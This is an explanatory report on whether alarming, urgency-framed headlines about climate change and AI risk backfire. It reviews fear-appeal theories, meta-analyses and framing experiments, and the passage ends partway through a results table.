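# Do Urgent Headlines About AI and Climate Risk Backfire?

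## What is an urgency-framed headline, and what would count as a backfire?

Urgency framing stresses that a problem is severe, imminent or in need of immediate action. Campaigners, scientists and journalists use it for many risks, including climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Critics have long argued that it defeats its own purpose because alarmed readers tune out, despair or stop trusting whoever alarmed them.

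*What do we mean when we say climate change is urgent?* (Wilson and Orlove, 2019) describes framing, a broader notion than urgency, as making one aspect of a situation more prominent and so promoting a particular account of the problem, its cause, its moral weight or its cure. The frame can change while the facts stay the same.

In October 2026, Time magazine ran the headline *Climate Change Is Accelerating Faster Than We Can Respond, Scientists Warn* (Shah, 2026) on a story about an annual survey of the planet's "vital signs", which found seven of 16 at record extremes. A neutral headline for the same finding might be "Seven of 16 climate indicators at record extremes, annual report finds". Time's version leads with the pace of change and presents it as a warning from scientists. Figures support the claim of acceleration, with warming of about 0.05°C per decade between 1880 and 1970 and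 roughly 0.36°C per decade between 2010 and 2024. The neutral version leaves out "faster than we can respond", which is a judgement about people.

Two headlines about the same resignation show the difference in urgency for AI. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned over what he saw as irresponsible development. MPR News ran the story as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). A day later, Fortune ran it under a headline that began *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) and described a former researcher who "quits in alarm". Both outlets credited the Associated Press. The MPR News headline is plainer but still includes "warning" and "dangers". A neutral version would be "Researcher leaves Anthropic, citing concerns about how companies develop AI".

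### Labels, deadlines, vivid harm and doom

Alarm is at least four different things, though its critics often treat it as one, and a headline can contain any of them without the others.

Strong labels are words such as "crisis" and "emergency", which Wilson and Orlove argue are not synonyms. A crisis is a turning point that may offer no way out, while an emergency implies that there is still time to prevent the harm by acting promptly. Urgency is a feeling, and people can have it about an opportunity as well as a threat. By these definitions, "climate emergency" leaves slightly more room for human action than "climate crisis", though probably few people skimming a headline notice the difference.

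Some urgent headlines set a deadline. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, projected that emissions would have to fall 45% by 2030 to keep warming below 1.5°C. Chaplain (2021) recounts how news articles turned this condition for meeting one temperature target into a claim that we had 12 years to save the planet. The protest group Extinction Rebellion named 2020 as the year by which the world had to change course. Bindman (2021) points out in *The double-edged sword of catastrophe climate reporting* that when a deadline passes and life goes on, cynics can call the whole issue sensationalised.

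A headline can convey urgency by describing vivid harm, without a label or a date. *How Climate News Framing Impacts Readers*, the Center for Media at Risk's summary of research led by Alyssa Sinclair, gives two versions of one story. In the first, climate change "threatens to destroy Alaska village" and homes are close to falling into the ocean. In the second, the villagers adapt. The first version is an example of crisis framing, a kind of urgency framing that emphasizes disaster and severity.

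A doom message is an extreme portrayal of a risk that stresses catastrophe and offers little or no way to avert it. After leading AI researchers backed Coxon's warning (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*), The Korea Daily ran *AI extinction risk* (2026), with a headline that ended "Top Researchers Warn Humanity Faces Doom". The headline leaves out efficacy, the belief that a response would work and that one can carry it out, alone or with others. A fear appeal, by contrast, shows people a threat and usually a way to avoid it.

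A study that replaces "climate change" with "climate emergency" in an otherwise identical text tests only a label, so its result is weak evidence of how readers respond to a headline like "Humanity Faces Doom".

### What a headline can change

Communicators usually say they want "engagement", but the word is too broad. Moser and Dilling (2011), in *Communicating Climate Change*, divide it into three parts: cognitive (people think about the issue and come to understand it), affective (they feel interest, concern or worry) and behavioural (they change what they do, at home or in politics). This division is useful, but the behavioural part still includes both a retweet and a year of volunteering.

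These outcomes run roughly from least to most demanding for the reader. Attention takes a click or a few seconds. Sharing takes a tap and puts a little of the reader's reputation at risk. Belief means accepting that the problem is real and serious, and concern means worrying about it, which is unpleasant. Policy support commits the reader to a position, at least on a questionnaire. Intention means promising to do something, and effortful action means doing it, such as giving money, writing to a legislator, insulating a house, or turning up to meetings. People can reach a later outcome without the earlier ones. They share articles they have not read, and support policies on problems that do not worry them.

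Two further outcomes, credibility and later avoidance, matter as much for the next message as for this one. Credibility is how much the reader trusts the report and the outlet. Later avoidance means staying away from the topic, or from news altogether. A survey can detect a loss of credibility within minutes, but an experiment that ends after one headline cannot detect later avoidance.

The same headline can raise one of these outcomes and lower another. In the invented results below, each of three groups of 10,000 randomly chosen people sees a different headline on the same story.

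| Readers out of 10,000 who... | Neutral headline | Urgent headline | Headline with a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| shared the article | 400 | 700 | 500 |
| said they were worried | 4,000 | 4,500 | 4,800 |
| supported a new law | 5,200 | 5,210 | 5,200 |
| wrote to a legislator | 200 | 120 | 300 |

An editor who looks only at the first row would call the urgent headline a success, while a campaigner who looks only at the last would call it a failure. For the extra sharing to make up for the lost letters, each share would have to bring in 200 new readers, assuming they behave like the original ones.

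Real results don't always follow this pattern. In Sinclair's research, crisis framing led people to donate more money but remember the content less well.

### Null results, weaker effects and true backfires

In this report, a backfire is an outcome that is worse, on a stated measure, than it would have been with a neutral message or no message. Only the last row of the table shows a backfire, with 120 letters instead of 200.

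The row on the new law shows a null result. Ten extra supporters in 10,000 is well within chance, so the urgent headline had no detectable effect. It could still have had one, because with groups of this size the figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 1.3 percentage points to a rise of about 1.5. The result is not evidence that the headline won support or did harm.

In the row on worry, the urgent headline raised the number of worried readers by 500 over the neutral version, while the headline with a remedy raised it by 800. Without the neutral column, the table would show only 4,500 against 4,800, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the urgent headline reduced worry. Comparing two persuasive messages can show which works better, but testing whether the weaker one backfired requires a group that saw the neutral headline or no headline.

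Showing that an urgent headline caused a backfire requires a control group and random assignment. People who choose to click on frightening headlines may have been more anxious, or more politically active, before they clicked. Comparing the public before and after a wave of alarming coverage has a similar weakness, since other things happen in the meantime. A neutral headline can itself shift opinion, so finding that an urgent headline does worse than a neutral one is different from finding that it does worse than no headline at all.

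Small samples can also mislead, especially when the outcome takes effort, such as writing a letter. Suppose each group had only 1,000 readers, and 12 wrote letters after the urgent headline against 20 after the neutral one. The proportions are the same as in the table, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. Few people take action that requires effort, so small experiments tend to return null results on the outcome campaigners care about most.

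The same wording can have no effect on one outcome and backfire on another. Grist reported in 2021 on a test in which the phrase "climate emergency" made no difference to policy support but slightly lowered trust in the news organisations using it.

### How the worry arose

Researchers warned against using fear well before newspapers began to write of a climate emergency. O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole (2009), in *Fear Won't Do It*, ran two studies of climate change images and icons. They concluded that frightening ones attract attention but are generally ineffective at producing genuine personal engagement, and that unthreatening images linked to everyday concerns tend to engage people most. By the distinctions above, being ineffective or less engaging than something else is not a backfire, although people often cite the paper as if it had found one.

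Moser and Dilling went further, writing that what grabs attention is often not "what empowers action" and that fear without an effective way to counter the threat frequently ends in denial, numbness and apathy. They advised using frightening material sparingly and always combining it with specific, workable solutions.

Part of their background was a fall in public concern about climate change, which polls in the United States, Britain and Australia showed at new lows at the end of 2009. Some commentators blamed "apocalypse fatigue", but without a control group the polls can't establish that cause. Moser and Dilling note that those months also brought a deep recession and, in many regions, a cooler year.

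Chapman et al. (2017) argued that both the "go positive" and "go negative" camps were misusing research on emotion, which does not support a simple choice between hope and fear.

In May 2019, the Guardian changed its style guide to prefer "climate emergency", "climate crisis" or "climate breakdown" to "climate change", and "global heating" to "global warming" (Owen, 2019, *From climate change to climate emergency, crisis or breakdown*). The newspaper did not ban the older terms. Its editor-in-chief, Katharine Viner, said it wanted to be accurate and communicate clearly, and that "climate change" sounded "rather passive and gentle" for what scientists were describing. Other outlets followed, including the Spanish news agency EFE and the Hindustan Times. The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation allowed the new terms in some cases but cautioned its staff that "climate crisis" could carry "a whiff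 of advocacy".

*From “Climate Change” to “Climate Crisis”?*, by Schäfer, Hase and colleagues, collects different kinds of objections. The German journalist Nick Reimer held that crises are short by definition, so the word poorly fits a change lasting centuries. The communication scholar Matthew Nisbet and the writer Andrew Revkin objected to presenting worst cases without their probabilities. Neither objection depends on readers giving up. Funmibi Ogunlesi, of a British network that trains climate organisers, made the backfire claim plainly, telling Bindman that emergency framing helps to raise concern but "fuels fatalism".

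Journalists took up the new words, mostly alongside the old ones. Schäfer and colleagues searched 89,887 articles from 16 newspapers in eight countries for nine urgent labels. About 2.5% of articles contained at least one before 2019, compared with 12.5% in 2019 and 17.1% in 2021. "Climate change" also became more common, rising from 68% of articles in 1996 to nearly 99% in 2021 and largely replacing "global warming". The figures for urgent labels are probably too low, because the sample included only articles that used neutral terms at least twice and would have missed any that used only "climate crisis". Wilson and Orlove, whose search included the urgent terms, found "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" each in under 1% of climate articles in every year before 2019, and then in more than 8% and 6% respectively.

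Some of the more striking proportional increases started from very low counts. For example, mentions of "climate emergency" in British newspapers rose from about two a month to 126, according to the analysis Bindman cites.

Oscar Stuhler, Iddo Tavory and Robin Wagner-Pacifici studied how nearly a quarter of a million American news articles discussed the future. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's summary of their 2026 paper, expressions of urgency, such as demands to act now, grew almost twentyfold from 2000. They rose briefly around events such as the 2020 California wildfires, then subsided. Plans and targets stayed about 16 years ahead throughout, so the typical target date moved about a year later each year.

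The climate scientist Michael Mann has made the best-known attack on "doomism". In Harvard Gazette's *Forget ‘doomers.’ Warming can be stopped, top climate scientist says* (2024), he argues that the science does not justify doomism and that it may lead to inaction. Discussing his book in Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The New Climate War*, he says that people who believe it is too late can end up as disengaged as people who deny the problem. Mann and Hotez (2025), in *Action on climate change faces new threat*, add that polluters and petrostates profit from the despair. Their examples are mostly hostile posts by self-described doomers, which show a bitter quarrel among people who want climate action but do not measure how doomism affects behaviour. Mann and Hotez call their own message one of "urgency and efficacy", so Mann's criticism of doomism is weak evidence against urgent headlines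 in general. They also count the climate scientist James Hansen as a "soft" doomist, partly for calling the 1.5°C and 2°C targets dead, though that is a forecast, and its accuracy does not depend on its effect on morale.

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that became a symbol of alarm about AI: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the prize-winning AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A short preamble said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to "open up discussion".

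The sentence concerns an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Yet it gives no deadline, describes no vivid harm, and begins with the word "mitigating". It implies that governments and companies could reduce the danger, though it gives an ordinary reader nothing in particular to do. The headline of the Center's own press release announced a risk of extinction "on Scale with Nuclear War", and the German broadcaster DW ran *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Both headlines mentioned extinction but not mitigation, so anyone who read no further got something closer to a doom message than the sentence the signatories had signed.

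## Does fear make people act or look away?

A headline that mentions extinction but not mitigation presents a threat without telling readers what can be done about it. Psychologists have studied how people respond to frightening messages since at least 1953, when Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described three defensive reactions. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises these as avoiding thoughts about the topic, becoming hostile to the communicator, and resisting the message by forgetting it, losing interest or playing down the danger. Critics of climate and AI alarm worry about much the same reactions.

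Yet many experiments have found that frightening people persuades them. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992) to explain why frightening messages sometimes work and sometimes fail. It is now probably the theory people most often have in mind when they say that alarm without a solution backfires.

### How the extended parallel process model works

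Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, sets out the model as two judgements, made in order.

Readers first judge the threat by how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to reach them (susceptibility). If the danger seems trivial or remote, they stop there and do nothing. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 American health officials said 80 million households should test for it. The test was cheap and simple, but the public hardly responded, because most people thought their own homes were safe.

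If the threat seems serious, readers become afraid and then judge whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). If the message addresses neither, they rely on what they already believe.

When people feel threatened but capable of responding, they think about the hazard and change their attitudes, plans or behaviour to reduce it. Witte calls this danger control. If they feel helpless, they turn to fear control, which means managing the fear instead of the hazard. They may avoid the subject, deny that it matters or decide that someone is manipulating them (a form of reactance). Perceived threat determines how strongly people respond, and perceived efficacy determines which response they have.

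People switch from acting to looking away at what Witte calls the critical point, where perceived threat overtakes perceived efficacy. At first, a little more threat leads someone with moderate efficacy to act more. Past the critical point, they stop trying to reduce the danger and try to manage their fear instead. If this is right, a campaigner could lose a sympathetic reader by making a good message scarier.

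Suppose two people read Time's headline that climate change is accelerating "faster than we can respond", and each considers writing to a legislator to support a clean-electricity law. These invented ratings run from 1 to 7.

| | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change will harm me | 6 | 6 |
| The harm will be severe | 6 | 6 |
| Total threat | 12 | 12 |
| This response would reduce the danger | 2 | 7 |
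| I am able to write the letter | 5 | 6 |
| Total efficacy | 7 | 13 |
| Efficacy minus threat | −5 | +1 |

Maya and Tom feel equally threatened. The model predicts that Tom will write the letter, while Maya will close the page or decide that the scientists are exaggerating. The headline's wording could contribute to Maya's reaction, since "faster than we can respond" is a reason to doubt that any response would work.

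Witte proposed the subtraction as a way to diagnose an audience before a campaign. It has two weaknesses. One is that a positive score can mean either that someone is ready to act or that they don't care. If Maya lived somewhere she thought safe and rated both threat items at 3, her score would be 7 minus 6, or +1, the same as Tom's, but the first step of the model implies that she would ignore the warning.

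The other weakness comes from a step the table leaves out. Before subtracting, Witte converts the ratings to standard scores, which measure how far each person is from the sample average. Standard scores always average zero, so roughly half of any audience will tend to fall on each side of the line. In Witte's two pilot studies of students who had read a message about preventing AIDS, the groups numbered 20 and 19 in the first and 78 and 67 in the second. The formula can rank readers by how inclined they are to denial, but it can't show whether an alarming headline has pushed most of them into denial.

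In the first pilot study, students with positive scores had more favourable attitudes to condoms than students with negative scores, but the difference in their intentions to use them could have been due to chance. Witte called the results preliminary. The students' beliefs had not been randomly assigned, so students may have rated condoms as more effective because they already liked them.

### Protection motivation theory

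The psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory in 1975 and revised it in 1983, and Witte borrowed heavily from it. In the theory, people weigh the severity of a danger and their own vulnerability against the rewards of carrying on as they are. They also weigh whether a response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy) against the drawbacks of responding. When both judgements favour action, they become motivated to protect themselves.

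Both theories predict that Tom is more likely than Maya to write the letter, but they differ on how the headline affects Maya. In Rogers's theory, people act mainly because of their beliefs, and fear plays a minor part. On the simplest reading, Maya just lacks a reason to act, which suggests that alarm without a remedy has no effect. Witte made fear central again, arguing that fear itself leads people to reject a message, while their beliefs about threat and efficacy lead them to accept it. On this account, the headline could truly backfire, because Maya may end up more dismissive than if she had never seen it.

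Few experiments can separate the two accounts, because few measure fear. Researchers typically vary how frightening a message is and infer the rest.

### Pooling the experiments

Meta-analyses of fear appeals combine the results of many experiments and usually report an effect size called d, the gap between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. If d is 0.3, the average person who saw the fear appeal scored higher than about 62% of the comparison group. This effect is modest for an individual but could matter across a large audience.

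Witte and Allen tested the model against earlier experiments in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000). Peters, Ruiter and Kok used much stricter criteria in *Threatening communication* (2013), including only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues gathered the largest collection of experiments to that date in *Appealing to Fear* (2015). Bigsby and Albarracín analysed self-efficacy and response efficacy separately in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (2022), and counted only intentions and behaviour as outcomes.

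| Review | Evidence | Effect of fear appeals | Did efficacy change it? | Did any condition backfire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen | 8 to 24 studies for each efficacy result | Strong appeals persuaded more than weak ones | Yes. Efficacy statements had effects of 0.23 to 0.35 | Strong fear with low efficacy produced the most defensive responses |
| Peters and colleagues | 6 studies | 0.31 when efficacy was high | Yes. Threat had no effect when efficacy was low | No reliable harm |
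| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples, 27,372 people | 0.29 | Yes. 0.43 with an efficacy statement, 0.21 without | None found |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | 0.31 | Response efficacy did: 0.35 with it, 0.18 without. Self-efficacy did not | None found |

The most important result for the backfire claim is that Tannenbaum and colleagues found a positive average effect, 0.21, for fear appeals without an efficacy statement. Their data supported the weak version of the efficacy hypothesis, in which fear without efficacy only does less good, over the strong version, in which it does harm. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide to the theory, warns that health messages "that don't explain how to reduce a risk can backfire". That is a fair statement of the theory, but it goes further than these averages support.

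Some individual experiments do seem to show a backfire. One in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection, by Smalec and Klingle, tested messages about bulimia and found an effect of −0.60 with low efficacy and +1.40 with high efficacy. But each comparison involved 22 people, too few to distinguish −0.60 from zero. A larger experiment, by Wong and Cappella, tested anti-smoking messages on about 280 people per comparison. The messages had almost no effect on intentions with low efficacy (−0.01) and a large positive effect with high efficacy (0.81).

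Witte's critical point implies that very frightening messages should sometimes do worse than moderately frightening ones. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 21 samples in which researchers had compared the two directly. The average difference was −0.05, with a margin of error of about 0.29 either way. Fear beyond a moderate level seems to add little, but the margin is wide enough that it could still help or harm somewhat.

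That result comes from comparing different people. Bigsby and Albarracín cite newer studies that followed the same people as their fear changed and found that persuasion rose with fear and then fell. Witte's idea could therefore still be right, because a comparison of group averages could miss a critical point that differs from person to person.

Bigsby and Albarracín's results fit poorly with both theories, which require people to believe that the remedy works and that they can carry it out. Adding self-efficacy information made no detectable difference, though only one of the 84 manuscripts they reviewed varied that information on its own, which weakens this finding. Messages that cast doubt on the remedy still had a positive average effect of 0.23, although only 17 comparisons tested them.

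They also examined 19 comparisons from experiments that varied efficacy within the fear appeals themselves. Fear appeals with efficacy information outperformed the others by 0.79, far more than the gap in the table. But some of the weaker messages told people that the response was difficult or ineffective, so part of the 0.79 may be due to those messages discouraging people.

The 2022 review does not independently confirm the 2015 one. Dolores Albarracín worked on both, and she and Bigsby started from the earlier list of studies and added only 15 comparisons.

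### Why the reviewers disagree

Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018), in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, argued that frightening people changes their behaviour only in specific, rare circumstances. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists seven published responses to them. Both sides find that fear appeals work best when people believe in a remedy. They disagree about what happens when people don't, largely because they count different experiments.

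Peters and colleagues wanted to test the theory directly, which requires varying threat and efficacy separately. Only six experiments did so and also measured behaviour, a small number from which to conclude that threat does nothing when efficacy is low. Tannenbaum and colleagues accepted any experiment in which one group saw more frightening material than another, which gave them far more data. But they compared messages with and without efficacy statements mostly across different experiments, which also differed in topic, audience and wording.

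The word "efficacy" also has two meanings in this dispute. Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether a message contained an efficacy statement, while the theory is about what the reader believes. Most people who see a frightening film about car crashes already know they can fasten a seat belt, so their efficacy is high even if the film never mentions seat belts. The 0.21 therefore combines people who knew of a remedy with people who did not. It is good evidence that communicators can sometimes leave the remedy unstated, but much weaker evidence about people who believe there is no remedy, who are the readers critics of doom messages worry about.

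Smokers are a hard case for the same reason. According to *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?* (2018), one of the replies to Kok and colleagues, their argument rests partly on the claim that smokers have little confidence in their ability to quit.

The comparison groups are also a problem. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared fear appeals with no message where they could, then with a neutral message, then with a milder fear appeal. They often couldn't tell from the published reports whether a "control message" was neutral or just less frightening. So some of their comparisons show only that a stronger fear appeal worked better than a milder one, and the stronger appeal could still have worked worse than no message.

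Fear appeals may affect what people say differently from what they do. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one score for each sample, and reported that separate analyses gave consistent results. But Bigsby and Albarracín report that when Peters and colleagues looked at behaviour alone, the overall effect of fear appeals was 0.11, which could have been due to chance.

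The clearest case of fear without action comes from research on driving. Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013), in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, pooled 13 experiments with 3,044 participants. Seeing a threatening message had a correlation of 0.64 with feeling afraid, but only 0.03 with driving outcomes measured in the laboratory. The second figure is a null result, which suggests that how frightened an audience looks is a poor measure of whether a campaign works.

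Research on vaccination has a similar gap. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, most of them published since 2020, and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that a flipchart with a fear appeal produced no more tetanus vaccinations than one without.

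### How far health results carry over to climate and AI

Sunscreen lowers a person's risk of skin cancer whatever everyone else does, but a household that cuts its carbon emissions faces almost the same danger from climate change as before. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so a household that cuts four tonnes reduces the total by one part in ten billion. Most people have no way to make even a comparably small reduction in the risk from advanced AI.

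A health message has to convince people that the remedy works and that they can use it. A political message also has to convince them that enough other people will act for their own contribution to count. Tom might be certain that a clean-electricity law would cut emissions, but also that one letter won't get it passed. The standard questionnaires, written to study condom use and cancer screening, don't measure that belief about other people. It is part of collective efficacy, and none of the four meta-analyses tested it.

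People who doubt that their actions will help may also be right more often here than they are about health. A message can correct a smoker who wrongly thinks quitting is useless. But a person who thinks that recycling will not stop sea levels rising is right, and telling them otherwise may make the messenger somewhat less credible.

The four reviews are probably a better guide to policy support than to action that takes effort, because people can support a law without believing their own contribution matters. Tannenbaum and colleagues found larger effects for behaviours people perform once (0.43) than for those they must repeat (0.21). If that pattern holds outside health, alarm should be more effective at getting people to sign a petition than to change their diet or volunteer for a year. Vaccination would then be a closer parallel to political action than smoking is, especially since a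 vaccinated person also protects others.

There is little direct evidence on environmental messages, and the two largest reviews differ. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.06 across 11 comparisons on environmental or social concerns, compared with 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average of 0.24 across 13 samples in a similar category, and no reliable differences between topics. Only the Tannenbaum review included attitudes, which may explain part of the gap. Neither average suggests that these messages backfire, but an effect of 0.06 would be close to useless for most campaigns.

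Witte applied the model to large technological hazards, and listed nuclear reactor accidents and DNA technology among the dangers that people dread, poorly understand and feel unable to control. Advanced AI probably belongs on that list. After the Chernobyl disaster, European governments tried to reassure the public that their own reactors were safe. Witte cites a poll near two French nuclear power stations in which most people wanted to know what could be done about accidents. While 11% wanted information about the risk of accidents, 40% wanted to know about measures to protect the public, and 43% about preventing accidents and the consequences of exposure.

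In the same discussion, Witte lists denial, ignoring the reactor, and "angry protests" among the fear-control responses of people living beside a reactor. In health campaigns it makes sense to count anger at the messenger as a failure, since it doesn't prevent any cancer. But when companies and governments create the danger, protest is one of the main things an individual can do about it. A study that scored climate or AI messages by Witte's categories could therefore count protest as a backfire when a campaigner would count it as a success. Researchers would at least need to separate anger at whoever wrote the headline from anger at whoever causes the danger.

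A lack of fear may not be what keeps people from acting. Wu, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of the Knowledge Mapping of Climate Change Communication Research*, report that people who are highly concerned about climate change rarely try to influence public policy. They describe work by Doherty and Webler, who found that such people were more likely to take public action if they thought that others were doing so and that it would be effective. This fits the role of efficacy in both theories, although taking action could also lead people to hold these beliefs.

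### Do reminders of death make people defensive?

Some critics of AI warnings rely on a different psychological theory, terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, awareness of death would fill people with dread if nothing protected them. A cultural worldview protects them by letting them feel part of something that will outlast them, and they gain self-esteem by living up to its standards. If the theory is right, reminders of death should make people defend their worldview more strongly and judge its critics more harshly.

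According to the theory, people respond to the thought of death in two stages. At first they push it away, for instance by disputing the information or telling themselves that the danger is far off. Once they are no longer consciously thinking about death, they try to bolster their self-esteem and worldview. A message that mentions death should therefore work better after a delay. It should also work better when the recommended behaviour raises self-esteem, and worse when people would have to give up something they are proud of, such as a tan.

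In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) apply the theory to AI. They are campaigners and policy specialists who want the public to demand regulation. They argue that a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" (the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares) catches people's attention but then triggers their defences, so most dismiss it. They even suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk.

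This argument rests on shaky evidence. In the usual experiment, some participants write about their own death while others write about a neutral or unpleasant subject, and all of them then judge people who praise or criticise their country. Early studies reported large effects. In Many Labs 4, led by Richard Klein and published in 2022, 17 laboratories repeated one of these experiments with 1,550 participants. Those who had written about death did not favour the pro-American author any more than the others did. The laboratories that had followed advice from the original researchers also found no effect.

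Pyszczynski and other defenders of the theory objected that an earlier version of the analysis included laboratories with fewer participants than the published plan required. They argued that the effect appeared in some of the remaining data once they removed those laboratories. Other statisticians then tried many combinations of exclusions and still found that the evidence was mostly against an effect. Bjørn Sætrevik and Hallgeir Sjåstad also failed to find one in two further experiments. These replications did not test several of the theory's other predictions, but worldview defence is its best-known prediction and the one that critics of extinction warnings need for their argument.

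Fear appeals offer another test of the theory, because many of them mention death, including 89 of the 248 in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection. They found no reliable support for the theory's predictions about self-esteem or delay, although the averages were in the predicted direction and some comparisons rested on only five or six samples. Messages that mentioned death still had a small positive effect on the same day (0.16), when people should have been trying hardest to push the thought away. After more than two weeks, the effect was 0.35. Warnings that smoking kills differ from warnings of human extinction, but if merely mentioning death made most people dismiss a message, these effects should have been zero or negative.

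Trippenbach and colleagues raise a counterexample themselves. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, was full of death, yet they count it among the productions that mobilised the public. They attribute its success to viewers' ability to relate it to their own experience, since they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This is reasonable, but it has nothing to do with the fear of death. It implies that warnings about AI fail, when they do, because the danger is hard to picture.

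## Do alarming messages get shared, and do they lead to action?

In most experiments on fear appeals, researchers give people a message to read. But most people who see a headline scroll past it, so alarming wording could first affect whether they open the article.

### Negative words and clicks

Some of the best evidence on clicks comes from Upworthy, a highly successful clickbait website. Its editors often wrote 25 headlines for a story and tested the most promising on randomly selected visitors to see which drew the most clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, with 53,699 headlines and more than 205 million views. All the headlines in a test led to the same story, so the news itself can't explain the differences in clicks.

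On average, 1.39% of views led to a click. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These effects are small. For a headline viewed 10,000 times, one more negative word would raise clicks from 139 to about 142.

Other features of a headline can matter far more than negative wording. Upworthy tested four headlines on a story about a little girl and some cartoons. All four contained a negative word ("crushed", "ugly", "heartbreaking" or "troubling"), but the best drew two-thirds more clicks than the worst.

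Negative words are also not necessarily alarming. The most common in the Upworthy headlines were "wrong", "bad" and "awful". When Robertson and colleagues sorted words by emotion, they found that sad words raised clicks slightly but fearful words lowered them, by about 0.7% for a typical (one standard deviation) increase. They had predicted the opposite. The result for anger was inconclusive. On this measure, fearful wording backfired slightly, though none of the seven topics they sorted the stories into was climate or the environment.

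Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may affect sharing more than clicking, and earlier researchers had found stronger effects on sharing. People click in private on whatever interests them, but they share in public what they want others to know they care about. If that is right, an editor who judges headlines by clicks and a campaigner who judges them by shares could reasonably reach different conclusions about fear.

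### Crisis headlines, donations and memory

Alyssa Sinclair's team, whose Alaska village headlines appeared earlier, tested sharing directly. *Affective framing of environmental news headlines influences engagement, donations, and memory* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments and an analysis of social media posts. For the experiments, the team wrote two new versions of real environmental headlines, one with crisis framing and one with opportunity framing, which stresses progress and what people are doing about the problem. They compared both versions with the original headlines.

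Both rewrites made people more willing to read and share the articles than the originals did. Crisis framing had the strongest immediate effects, increasing sharing and donations of real money to charity. It therefore did not backfire on donations, which take more commitment than the easy reactions that critics often concede alarm can produce.

Crisis framing made people worse at remembering peripheral details, while opportunity framing improved their memory of the news. Someone who read the crisis version of the Alaska story might remember that a village was about to fall into the sea but forget where it was or what the residents planned to do. Sinclair and colleagues point out that forgetting or distorting such details can leave people more open to misinformation later.

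An earlier conference abstract, *Affective Framing of Information Influences Engagement, Donations, and Memory*, reports that the two experiments had 687 participants and explains why the team expected this trade-off. On their account, a threat creates "imperative" motivation, which drives people to act at once but narrows their attention. A future goal creates "interrogative" motivation, which leads people to look for information and remember more of it. The memory test took place the next day, so the difference in memory lasted at least overnight.

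Based on these findings, the Center for Media at Risk recommended that journalists use crisis framing for immediate metrics and opportunity framing for informing the public and "supporting sustained actions". The advice on opportunity framing goes beyond the evidence. Better memory might help people act later, but the experiments measured immediate donations, and crisis framing did better on those.

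Sinclair Lab's *News Engagement* describes a third study, which collected more than 25,000 climate headlines that 13 major news outlets had posted on social media between 2010 and 2024. The researchers used a large language model to classify the headlines. Posts with crisis or opportunity framing both drew more likes, reposts and replies than neutral ones.

This finding agrees with the experiments but is weaker evidence, because the outlets did not choose their framing at random. A hurricane that destroys a town gets crisis framing, and people would probably share that news whatever the framing. Replies are also ambiguous, since people who think a headline is hysterical often reply to say so.

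### An experiment in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of alarming climate messages, an experiment on 59,440 people in 63 countries, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They tested 11 messages and exercises, all proposed by behavioural scientists, against a control group that read a passage from Dickens's *Great Expectations*.

One of the 11 was close to a doom message. Participants read that climate change was happening much faster than scientists had thought, and that readers who worried mainly about starving polar bears and rising seas were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". The text came with pictures, and participants rated their emotions before and after reading it.

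Afterwards everyone faced the same four measures.

| Outcome | What participants did | Most effective of the 11 | Average result of the doom message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Rated four statements, such as "Climate change is a global emergency" | Making climate change feel close to home (+2.3%) | No fall |
| Policy support | Rated nine policies, such as carbon taxes and public transport | Writing a letter to a child who will read it as an adult (+2.6%) | No fall |
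| Sharing | Said whether they would post a climate tip on social media | The doom message (+12.1%) | +12.1% |
| Effort | Did a tedious task to pay for planting trees | None | Fewer trees |

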